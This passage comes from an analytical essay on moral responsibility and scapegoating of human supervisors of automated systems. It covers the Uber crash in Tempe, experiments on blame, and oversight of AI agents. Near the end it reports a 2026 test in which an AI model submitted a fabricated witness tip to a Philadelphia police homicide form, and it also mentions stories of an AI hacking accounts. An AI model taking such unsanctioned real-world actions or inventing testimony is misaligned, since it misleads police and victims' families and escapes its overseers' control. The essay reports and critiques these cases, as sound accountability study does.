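Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, and with it the evidence that something was moving steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing there.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then did nothing for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". Its engineers had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently, and they relied on the driver to step in. The car gave the driver no warning when the delay began. When it ended, avoiding Herzberg would have taken harder braking than the software allowed, and Uber had not programmed the car to brake hard only to make a collision less severe. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds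 before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with that braking on, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB found that she looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her final glance lasted from about six seconds before the impact until one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed that she hadn't touched it. Fox News reported that her lawyers later said she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber staff while the programme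 played on another phone.

An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her more slowly. The road was lit, nothing blocked the view, and in a test under the same lighting a police officer saw a colleague in similar clothes from 637 feet away.

The investigators also found many failings at Uber's self-driving division, which had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each test car. Uber then cut this to one so that it could run more cars, while others such as GM's Cruise used two (Fortune, 2019). Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, in less than a year they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked on Vasquez, who had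 received a reward for her performance a few months earlier.

Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported.

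### What Vasquez, Uber and the regulators answer for

Vasquez is to blame for not watching the road. That was her job, the brake worked, and she had several seconds to use it. The Arizona State Law Journal discusses whether we can reasonably expect anyone to respond instantly in a situation like hers. We can't, but she needed to respond instantly only because she had been looking away.

The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Complacency partly excuses a wandering mind, but it is a much weaker excuse for deciding to run a television programme within view for the whole trip. If her lawyers' account is correct, her employer's messages helped to distract her and she is less to blame. She pleaded guilty, so no jury had to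 decide the matter.

Uber bears more responsibility. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare drivers for people crossing away from crosswalks, and drivers said they met such people routinely. The company therefore knew about the danger, but relied on drivers to handle it while testing software that did not account for it. It also had evidence that drivers used their phones, yet it removed the colleague who would have noticed. Uber switched off Volvo's automatic braking because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the car couldn't rank competing commands, but its engineers solved both problems after the crash. Uber had time to think about these decisions, and this kind of accident was foreseeable, so the case fits Köhler, Roughley and Sauer's claim that negligence is enough for responsibility.

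The regulators are answerable for letting the tests go ahead on these terms. Arizona had no process for examining a company's safety plans before the company tested cars on public roads. Seventeen days before the crash, the governor ordered companies testing cars with nobody inside to submit a written statement of compliance, but Uber didn't have to because its cars had a driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration invited companies to assess their own safety but didn't require it. It is uncertain whether a stricter process would have saved Herzberg, so the case for demanding an explanation from these agencies is stronger than the case for punishing them.

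The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing as a contributing factor and thought drugs might have affected her judgement. That doesn't reduce what the others owed her. Arizona law requires drivers to take care to avoid any pedestrian on any road, including one crossing where she shouldn't.

The Tempe crash is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, since the operators Elish describes have little control, while Vasquez had plenty and misused it. The outcome was still unfair because prosecutors charged only her, although people with more power and more time to think had made the accident more likely.

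### Whether human oversight protects the system

Arizona asked fewer questions because there was a person in the driver's seat. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that this is a general danger. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, for example in courts or welfare offices. He argues that people generally can't do what the policies require, since they defer to bad advice, override good advice and fail to correct for bias. The requirement then makes matters worse, because it reassures the public about systems that officials might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. It also gives agencies and software vendors someone else to blame.

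Green argues that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject that justification.

*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) argues that people commit a distinct wrong when they use technology in a decision in a way that obscures their own responsibility for it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that many AI safety methods, such as filters and monitoring after release, end up passing responsibility for safety to front-line developers or to users. A manager could both obscure their own responsibility and pass it to a subordinate by telling the public that the algorithm made a decision and telling an inquiry that a clerk approved it.

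Companies still have good reason to name an accountable person. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group advised them to name a human who is accountable for every decision an AI agent makes, because courts, regulators and boards need someone to hold responsible. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) points out that the same guidance also tells companies to govern the whole system, which is much harder than naming someone.

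The strongest reason to name one person as responsible for an automated system is that it affects what people do before an accident. Someone who knows they will have to explain the system's failures has a motive to ask how it was tested and a reason to refuse to approve it. If no one is named, each department can assume that another one asked. Naming someone also helps an injured person get a reply, since a committee can take months to decide who should answer a letter.

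All of this supports naming somebody who can change or stop the system, such as the executive who approved its use, but not the clerk who presses the button. Naming the executive is compatible with Green's proposal, since the executive could be required to produce the evidence Green asks for. Whether the named person should also have to answer for failures they could not have prevented is a separate question.

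### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Companies often have someone much more junior explain a system's decisions. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who regularly used AI systems or other decision software. The doctors treated the software as an assistant and made the final decision themselves. The five finance workers, however, had to tell customers whether the software had approved or refused their loans, and explain why.

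Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". One banker said that customers don't ask the system why it refused them, because "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. The officer could only apologize to the other. Two branch managers had seen refusals that didn't account for the reason for a bankruptcy, such as a medical insurance problem or a natural disaster. The software gave them few ways to add that information.

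The managers and shift workers in the study could sometimes depart from the software's proposals, but they had to justify it. A recruiting director said that once the AI has made a recommendation, choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending." That feeling, like the written justifications some employers demand, gives people a reason to defer to the software.

Lee and colleagues describe the shared problem as an asymmetry between accountability and authority, in which workers stay accountable for outcomes that the AI has largely decided. Their 16 interviews are too few to show how common this is. The loan officers' case also shows that explaining a decision is different from being answerable for it. A loan officer may owe a customer courtesy and whatever information the bank supplies, but the bank is responsible for giving reasons for the refusal. If it has none, the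 customer's complaint is against the bank.

### Responsibility in agent workflows

AI agents can pass parts of a task to one another, which makes it harder to find the person who owes the explanation. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty (2026)* describes a coordinating agent that has nominal authority but little information about how the other agents reach their results, and an agent further down that carries out the action without information about its wider purpose. In a human organisation, the chain of command would at least show who was in charge.

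*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* argues that causation is spread over so many developers, suppliers and operators that none of them reaches the threshold for culpability. This inference is doubtful because a small causal share doesn't entail a small amount of blame. If several people push a car over a cliff together, each can bear serious blame despite supplying only part of the force. Similarly, if a supplier knowingly sells a component that deletes customers' files, its blame isn't reduced by the number of other companies that contributed to the product.

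Contracts tend to push responsibility towards the user. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering (2026)* examined the terms of service for software engineering agents and found that they treat whatever an agent does as an extension of what its user intended, and hold the user responsible for the output however much the agent did alone. So a user could be contractually responsible for an accident even if philosophers could find no one morally culpable.

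*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) explains how a conscientious reviewer can end up in the customer's position. In many software companies, AI agents write changes to the code, automated tests check them, and a person approves each one. If each change takes 20 minutes to understand properly, the reviewer can understand 24 in an eight-hour day. If 200 arrive each day, the reviewer has less than two and a half minutes for each and starts to approve whatever passes the tests. An approval leaves the same record whether the reviewer read the change carefully or only glanced at it.

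Romanchuk and Bondar say that a responsibility vacuum exists when a decision takes effect and nobody has both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Adding automated tests can widen the vacuum. They may catch more errors, but they also give a hurried reviewer more green ticks to look at instead of the code.

Romanchuk and Bondar derive their argument from assumptions, with no data on actual reviewers, but the arithmetic is hard to avoid if agents keep getting faster. The responsibility vacuum they describe is narrower than its name suggests, because it concerns only the single approval. Although nobody understood the change that broke the product, somebody decided that one person should approve 200 changes a day, and could have worked out in a minute what that would do to the quality of the reviews. Whoever made that decision can be responsible for ordinary recklessness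 or negligence. Romanchuk and Bondar's own remedy also places responsibility above the single approval, since they want companies to make someone responsible for whole batches of changes or for the system that produces them.

*Intelligent AI Delegation (2026)* proposes a contractual remedy for long chains of agents, called a liability firebreak. At set points, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human user for new authority. Since an agent has no money and can't be at fault, a company would have to back any liability the agent accepted. Asking the user too often could recreate the problem of the hurried reviewer.

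### A test for fair blame

Four questions help to distinguish fair blame from scapegoating. They restate the control and knowledge conditions in a form that an inquiry could use, and add one about the person's position at work:

- **Power:** Could the person have done something that would have prevented or reduced the harm?
- **Information:** Did they know that something was wrong, or could they have found out with reasonable care?
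- **Time:** Did they have long enough to understand the problem and act?
- **Standing to refuse:** Could they have said no without a penalty that few people would accept?

Standing differs from power because a working stop button is of little use to someone who will lose their job for pressing it. If the answer to all four questions is yes and the supervisor still neglected their duty, it is fair to blame them. If any answer is no, and the supervisor didn't cause that, blaming them for the harm is scapegoating.

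| Person | Power | Information | Time | Standing to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez, in the seconds before the crash | Yes | Yes, if she had looked | Yes | Yes |
| Managers who left one driver in each Uber car | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loan officer relaying an automated refusal | No | Very little | Irrelevant | No |
| Recruiter who doubts an AI recommendation | Yes | Often | Usually | Yes, at some cost |
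| Reviewer with 200 changes a day | Yes, over each change | No | No | Depends on the employer |

The clause about causing one's own ignorance matters for Vasquez. She didn't know that Herzberg was in the road, but only because she was looking at something else.

An inquiry also has to put the questions to everyone involved, and not stop at the first person who fails to give a good answer. It was fair to blame Vasquez, but she was not the only person who owed an explanation. Studies of how the public assigns blame are relevant because jurors or journalists may not want to keep asking.

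The answers to these questions can also differ between actions by the same person. The reviewer isn't to blame for missing a fault in change number 137. But after a week at that pace, the reviewer knows that the approvals mean very little, and telling a manager so takes five minutes. Unless the employer punishes people for such warnings, a reviewer who says nothing for a year is partly to blame for letting others rely on those approvals. If the reviewer does speak up and the manager demands the same pace, the inquiry should question the manager.

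## Experiments on blame and on the supervisor's sense of responsibility

Jurors, journalists and managers often decide who takes the blame when an automated system fails. Psychologists study how ordinary people make such judgements, usually by asking them to read a short story about an accident and rate how much each party is to blame. The ratings help predict when people are likely to blame the supervisor unfairly, but they do not prove who deserves blame, because most people could agree and still be unfair. Other experiments measure how responsible supervisors feel, and those feelings can be just as mistaken.

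### When the driver and the car both fail

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) describes cars with two drivers, a first who drove and a second who watched and could take over. In the first of three studies, 786 Americans read about a car in which each driver was either a human or a machine. In one story, the first driver was keeping safely to its lane when the second swerved and killed a pedestrian. In another, the first driver headed straight for a pedestrian and the second did nothing. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death, on 100-point scales. The blame and causation ratings did not differ significantly, so Awad and colleagues combined them.

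When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether it was human or not. A machine that wrongly overrode a human scored 84, and a human who wrongly overrode a machine scored 87. When both drivers failed, the ratings looked different:

| Who drove | Who watched | Rating of the one who drove | Rating of the one who watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
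| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

The third row describes a supervisor on the loop. Participants rated that supervisor 73, almost the same as a human who failed to correct another human. They rated the machine 57, about 10 points lower than when a second machine was watching it. So participants were no harsher on a supervisor when the driver was a machine, but they were more lenient towards the machine when its supervisor was human. A second study, with 779 participants, showed the same leniency. Participants rated a fully automated car that killed a pedestrian 76, compared with 60 for a car that a human should have corrected.

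Awad and colleagues don't know why this happens. Participants rated the human and machine drivers as equally competent, so low expectations of machines don't explain it. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) suggests a possible explanation. In three studies with 1,153 participants, how much people blamed an AI system depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. People who are unsure about this may prefer to blame a human if one is also at fault.

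Awad and colleagues worry that juries will go too easy on manufacturers. Before the 1960s, people similarly blamed car crashes on bad driving, and manufacturers had little reason to design cars that protected their occupants. The worry is reasonable, but the ratings don't show that participants were unfair to supervisors, since the supervisor in the story could have steered away from the pedestrian and didn't.

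The pattern disappeared in a third study, with 973 participants, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one person and hitting five. Kemmelmeier (2021) and two co-authors found in five studies that people mostly blamed the human when both drivers made errors. But *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, found no such preference among 628 participants who read about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, human or machine. In the last of the paper's three studies, those who blamed one agent more blamed the other less, as if dividing a fixed amount of responsibility.

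### Drivers who could not take over in time

The supervisors in those stories had a real chance to prevent the death. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked about drivers whose chance was much smaller. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and analysed the answers of the 238 who passed the attention checks. Each participant read one of five versions of a story in which a partly automated car meets a situation it can't handle and signals its driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to take over, and the car crashes. In one version the driver had been watching the road the whole time, and in the others the driver was looking for a podcast, reading the news, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

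Participants understood that distraction made it harder to avoid the crash. They rated distracted drivers as less aware of the situation, and less aware drivers as less able to take control. But a driver's perceived ability to take control hardly affected how responsible participants held the driver. In the statistical model, a driver rated ten points less able was rated less than one point less responsible, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Participants rated the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. They held distracted drivers more responsible than the attentive one, but did not clearly distinguish between drivers who had chosen to do something else and drivers whose minds had wandered.

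Many participants reasoned that the driver, by buying or using the car, had agreed to supervise it, or should have known what the manual required. The few who mentioned that people get distracted easily and need time to react held the driver less responsible. Of the original 250 participants, 201 had never or only rarely driven a partly automated car, so most had little experience of the job they were judging.

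Beckers and colleagues argue that drivers should not bear more responsibility than their ability to avoid the crash warrants. This assigns too little blame to the driver who was reading the news, because that driver is responsible for deciding to read. The argument is much stronger for the daydreamer, because people don't usually decide to let their minds wander. It is strongest for the driver who was paying full attention and still could not react in time, like the supervisor in version three.

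The experiment has two other weaknesses. Participants rated how "responsible" each party was, which could mean causing the crash, having a duty to prevent it or deserving blame for it. Participants were also told that the holiday daydream, meant to be a long distraction, lasted "a few seconds", so the comparison between long and short distractions is unreliable.

People sometimes take a loss of control into account. In *Human and machine drivers*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023) found that participants held the human less responsible when the car was more automated, partly because they thought the human had less control. The two results are compatible if people notice what a car's design allows its driver to do but pay less attention to how hours of watching affect the driver's mind.

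### A fatal mistake in a hospital

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, tested whether a supervisor's place in the loop affects how people assign responsibility. Participants read about an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency and gives one patient too low a priority, and the patient dies a preventable death. They then rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. In the first experiment, each of 260 people read one of three versions, in which the nurse had to authorise each decision, the nurse intervened only when necessary, or the hospital had ceded control to the system.

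Participants blamed the nurse about equally in the loop and on the loop, and far less out of the loop. The drop was more than 1.39 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large. They blamed the AI about equally in all three versions. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* similarly reports that participants thought the supervisor of a supervised AI or robot was more responsible, and deserved more punishment, than the supervisor of a completely autonomous one.

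Baum and Laux distinguish between approving a decision and being able to veto it, but participants in the hospital experiment apparently gave this difference no weight. That is reasonable if the nurse had the same chance to notice the mistake in both cases.

A second experiment, with 520 people, added the two requirements of meaningful human control: that the system responds to the right reasons and that someone suitable understands it. The system met these requirements in half the stories and failed them in the other half. Failure modestly raised the ratings of the IT staff and the board, accounting for about 2% and 3% of the variation in their respective ratings. The nurse's rating didn't change.

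This result is more troubling for supervisors than the first. A nurse will probably find it harder to catch a system's errors when the system ignores important reasons and no suitable person understands it. Participants saw more fault in the people at the top but no less in the nurse, who may have been a moral crumple zone. Both can be fully to blame, but participants had a reason to ask whether the nurse could have done better, and there is no sign in their ratings that they did. However, the experiments used a single medical story, and the published summary does not give its full wording, so it is hard to say how much the nurse could have known.

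Lima and colleagues found that people blamed an AI's users more when its decision seemed more harmful, whereas blame for its developers depended more on whether the decision seemed fair. Two nurses who overlook the same kind of AI error could therefore face very different reactions if one patient dies and the other waits an extra hour. Simple explanations of the AI's decisions made no difference to how much participants blamed the AI, its developers or its users. Openly discriminatory explanations increased blame for the developers and users, but not for the AI.

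### Supervisors who are present or absent

None of these experiments compared a supervisor who was in danger with one who was safe. The nurse was never at risk, and the cars in Awad and colleagues' stories hit pedestrians, which is seldom dangerous for the people inside.

The closest comparison is in *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024), which reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants, including people from China and South Korea. Participants read about a vehicle that injured a pedestrian. Its user was the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a driverless taxi or a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of these users could control the vehicle, but participants held the users of driverless vehicles more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. Participants expected the users of driverless vehicles to have foreseen what might happen, but did not think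 they had more control.

The result was the same whether or not the user was in the vehicle. This is only weak evidence that people don't care whether someone shares the danger. The users couldn't stop the vehicle, so they were not supervisors, and a pedestrian accident would have put them in little danger anyway. The finding also concerns the difference between driverless vehicles and ordinary taxis, which could stay the same even if people blamed absent users slightly more than present ones in both cases.

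These experiments don't show whether the public would blame Ben more than Amira, less, or the same. A direct test would be easy to run, with one group reading about Amira on her bus and another about Ben in his office. The stories would have to leave out Amira's bruised knee, because sympathy for her injury could lower how much readers blame her.

### How responsible supervisors feel

The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues also measured how responsible supervisors felt. After their ten flights, the 274 participants rated their agreement with the sentence "I was responsible for the crash of the drone." People who could select only one action agreed less than people with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood less about it. There was no detectable difference between having two, four and six options.

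Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making supervisors feel less responsible, as long as some meaningful choice remains. But removing options didn't make the drone flights detectably safer until only one option was left, so a company may have to choose between safer flights and a supervisor who feels responsible for them.

The participants' feelings of responsibility also seem to have been a poor guide to how much control they had. Faas and colleagues arranged the tenth flight so that every available action led to a crash. People with six options were therefore as powerless as people with one, but they felt more responsible. Earlier flights may explain part of the difference, because people with more options had made more mistakes on them. Even so, the result suggests that giving supervisors useless options could lead them to accept responsibility for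 accidents they could not have prevented.

Participants rated the developer's responsibility similarly in every group, so those with a single option did not simply pass their own responsibility to the developer. Ratings of the AI's responsibility differed only between the group with one option and the group with six. The participants were watching videos, few are likely to have flown a drone, and nobody got hurt. The experiment was also designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small difference between two options and six.

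Working with a machine can make people feel more responsible. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 1,801 participants. Participants read about a two-member team that handled bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. It was unclear which member was at fault. In one study, people who imagined themselves in the team gave themselves 56 points out of 100 for responsibility if their colleague was an AI and 45 if it was another human. People who judged somebody else in the same position gave that person 64 points with an AI colleague and 55 with a human one.

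Having an AI colleague raised the human's rating by about ten points, whoever was judging. People were also more lenient with themselves than with others, by a similar amount, whether the colleague was an AI or a human. Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague. Participants may have reasoned that the human was the one with a real choice, because the AI could only work within limits that other people had set.

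That explanation also fits the drone experiment, where people felt less responsible once the software had taken away their choice. But it doesn't make the extra responsibility fair. Nothing in the story suggested that the human had caused the mistake, and a bank's software may make most of the decisions even if people think of it as a constrained assistant. The participants also only imagined doing the job, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their planned analysis in advance, so they could more easily have chosen a favourable one afterwards.

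### Doing a task and watching someone else do it

Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, compared how people judged their own responsibility with how people watching them judged it. They used the factory task from their work on ResQu, a measure of a human's causal share. In each of 30 pairs of engineering students, one student judged 100 items with each of two alert systems while the other sat behind and watched. The watching student, whom Douer and Meyer call the "observer", could not intervene. The student doing the task had the final say over each item and so was much more like a supervisor.

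Both students then rated how much the first had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 7. When the system was no better than the student, the students doing the task gave themselves 4.5 and the onlookers gave them 4.2. When the system was much better, the ratings fell to 2.5 and 3.1. Both groups realised that people contribute less with a better system, but the onlookers saw a smaller difference. At the end, the students doing the task reported relying much more on the better system, while the onlookers thought those students had relied on it only slightly more.

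The two groups also explained poor results differently. Students doing the task thought they were better than the weaker system at spotting defective items, although Douer and Meyer had made the two equally good. Onlookers rated the weaker system slightly above the student if they saw that system first, but the difference could have been due to chance. After a real accident, the operator might blame the equipment while the manager blames the operator.

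Like several employees interviewed at the dairy, Douer and Meyer warn that managers may hold operators responsible for bad results even when the operators were right to trust the machine. This experiment only modestly supports the warning. Averaged over both systems, the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, and with the better system the gap was about half a point. The questions were about contribution rather than blame, and participants lost only a point or two for a mistake, so a manager who has to apologise to an injured customer might be much harsher.

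### Distance and the moral buffer

Supervisors' sense of responsibility matters partly because it may affect what they do. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, proposed that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves ethically from harm they cause through it. One of her examples is APACHE, a system that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only to inform doctors, but a doctor who routinely followed it might come to feel that the computer had decided to switch off a patient's life support. Another is a military planning tool with a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature. Cummings thought the dog might make it easier for users to forget that they were planning people's deaths.

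The moral buffer is a hypothesis that Cummings did not test. It combines the idea that people treat the machine as the one making the decision with the idea that they care less about victims who are far away. For the first idea, Cummings cites interviews in which 29 male computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for errors, which is weak evidence about how a nurse or a pilot would behave.

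The evidence for the second idea is better. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a "learner", an actor who received no shocks. According to Cummings, 70% of participants refused when they could see the learner, but only 35% refused when the learner was somewhere else. The learner's distance made a difference even though the participants were safe in both cases.

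This matters for the proposal to make supervisors share the risk. Moving a supervisor to a distant office keeps them out of danger, but it also hides the people who might get hurt. If hiding those people is part of what weakens the supervisor's sense of responsibility, a company could reverse that part by giving the supervisor a clear view of the street, without putting anyone else at risk. The Ukrainian drone pilots who spared Ruslan Anitin could see him raise his hands.

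Cummings also relies on the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who reported that soldiers sometimes refuse to kill at close quarters but almost never refuse to fire from far away. That comparison can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of danger, because soldiers at long range are usually also safer. Milgram's participants were obeying a person rather than supervising a machine. Neither case shows how working through a screen affects someone whose job is to prevent harm.

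If an interface does weaken people's sense of responsibility, an employer might try to restore it with a reminder. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested reminders on people choosing job applicants with the help of an AI system. Participants who read that they were responsible for the decision did not check the system's recommendations more thoroughly than those who received only general information, but participants who read that the system could make errors did. Participants who checked more thoroughly also tended to choose better applicants.

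Having to justify their performance reduced people's errors in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulations, and it may reduce errors more than being told they are responsible. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports that people said they accepted responsibility when using a self-driving car, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong. The more they trusted the car, the less they kept track of the road.

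### Giving a machine a convenient goal

Some supervisors also tell the machine what to aim for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid participants more for reporting higher rolls of a die, so participants could profit by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting. When they could only set the machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

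A vague goal seems to make cheating easier because nobody has to ask for a lie. A manager who tells drone software to "prioritise punctuality" could benefit in the same way from risks the manager would never have ordered explicitly. The experiments don't show that this would happen, though. The cheating cost the researchers small sums and injured nobody, and the participants were giving instructions rather than watching for errors. They were also equally safe in every condition, so the experiments didn't test the effect of sharing a danger.

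People who delegate in this way may also escape some of the blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment (2026)* describes stories in which one party tells another to make money, and the second decides on its own to hack bank accounts. Participants blamed the hacker more than the party who had set the goal, whichever one was the AI. That seems fair if the person who set the goal had no idea what would follow, but it is much too lenient if they chose a vague goal because they expected the machine to cheat and preferred not to know.

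### Distress among remote drone crews

Evidence from the crews of armed drones suggests that distance does not always protect people from the moral weight of what they do. These crews often work thousands of miles from the fighting and go home at the end of a shift. In a 2014 study, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. That was lower than the 10–18% they cited for military personnel returning from deployment, but it means that dozens of operators had serious symptoms although no enemy could reach them.

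Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 Air Force pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for differences such as age and previous mental health problems, they found similar rates of mental health diagnoses and counselling in the two groups.

Neither study isolates the effect of physical safety. Drone crews and other pilots do different work, and both may hide symptoms for fear of losing permission to fly. Drone crews also complain of long hours, rotating shifts and too few staff, which could themselves cause illness. They often watch a target for days before an attack and then see the results on high-quality video. Screens can make operators feel closer to a victim as well as more distant, so Cummings's buffer may depend on what the screen shows.

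These crews show that a person can be safe from physical harm and still suffer because of harm to others. Employers therefore shouldn't assume that a supervisor at a desk has nothing to lose. However, distress doesn't measure guilt, since people may suffer after a justified attack or feel nothing after a careless one. The supervisor in version three might lose sleep for weeks over the broken shoulder without being to blame for it.

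## Answering for actions that nobody reviewed

An AI agent can take thousands of small actions in a week, so the person supervising it may never see the one that hurts somebody. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with a research-group leader whose AI secretary sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and turns down unimportant requests. It handles dozens of items an hour, and it would save her little time if she had to approve each one.

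Suppose the secretary handles 40 items an hour, or 1,600 in a forty-hour week. The leader would need nearly 27 hours to spend one minute on each. If she instead reads 80 items picked at random, she has a 5% chance of seeing any particular harmful message, and the secretary will already have sent it.

Reading everything might not help either, because harm can build up from actions that each look reasonable. Students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, when the leader's diary is already full of meetings with collaborators and journalists. The secretary has a good reason to refuse each student, but by the end of the week the leader is neglecting her students without deciding to. The secretary may also have a good reason each time it sends an unpublished manuscript to somebody who asks, until half a dozen people have a confidential paper. A weekly summary might reveal either pattern,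 but only after the students had missed their meetings and the manuscript had got out.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, at 11:27 p.m., the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. It wrote that it might have information about a killing and said it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The model had seen nobody, and the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

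The model's developer, Anthropic, was running an automated test. The model had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

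The tip was marked as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police, who say they heard about it on 7 October, called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic describes this and several other incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and says that they had minimal effects in the real world.

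Something like this can go unnoticed partly because there are so many logs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for other tests in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. A person reading one transcript a minute for eight hours a day would need about a million working days to read them all. Software can search them much faster, but somebody first has to think of what it should look for.

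### Who was supervising

Nobody approved the tip, and no published account mentions anyone watching who could have stopped it. But people at Anthropic had chosen the task, written the instructions, connected the model to real websites and decided how to check the logs. They were its supervisors, although they did this work before and after the test.

They had control, because they could have blocked the model from submitting forms. They also had enough knowledge, because random web pages often contain forms, and a form on a real website usually sends a message to a real person. Nobody could have predicted a false tip about this particular killing, but whoever left forms out of the instructions seems to have been careless, though perhaps only slightly. The published accounts don't say who that was or how much time they had to prepare the test.

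Anthropic owes an explanation to the police and arguably to the victim's family, who have an interest in detectives not wasting time on invented witnesses. But the police didn't know there was anything to ask about until Anthropic told them. Baum and colleagues describe answerability partly as other people's power to demand reasons, and people can't use that power if they don't know something has happened to them. A supervisor's duty to answer must therefore include a duty to look for harm and report it.

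Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police. It said that it shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete, but it could have sent a short warning the day it found the tip and a full explanation later.

### Setting the limits beforehand

Baum and colleagues propose that someone who can't review an agent's actions should do most of the supervising before the agent starts. They build on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of what a supervisor does: plan the task, teach it to the machine, monitor the machine, intervene when necessary, and learn from the result. With a fast agent, monitoring and intervening become impractical, so the supervisor has to rely more on planning, teaching and learning.

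Managers already supervise people like this when they set goals and check the results later. But a human secretary learns what the office cares about from colleagues and can ask when something is unclear. The research leader can't assume that an AI secretary has picked up the same things, so she has to write them down. Baum and colleagues call the result a "normative agenda", and it has four parts. For the secretary, they might look like this:

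- **Purposes:** Keep the correspondence moving, and put students ahead of journalists when both want the same hour.
- **Limits:** Never send unpublished work to anyone outside the project.
- **Considerations:** Where no rule settles the matter, give weight to the leader's duty to mentor students and to her collaborators' trust.
- **Escalation rules:** Ask the leader when a request is unlike any earlier one, or when the week's refusals to students reach five.

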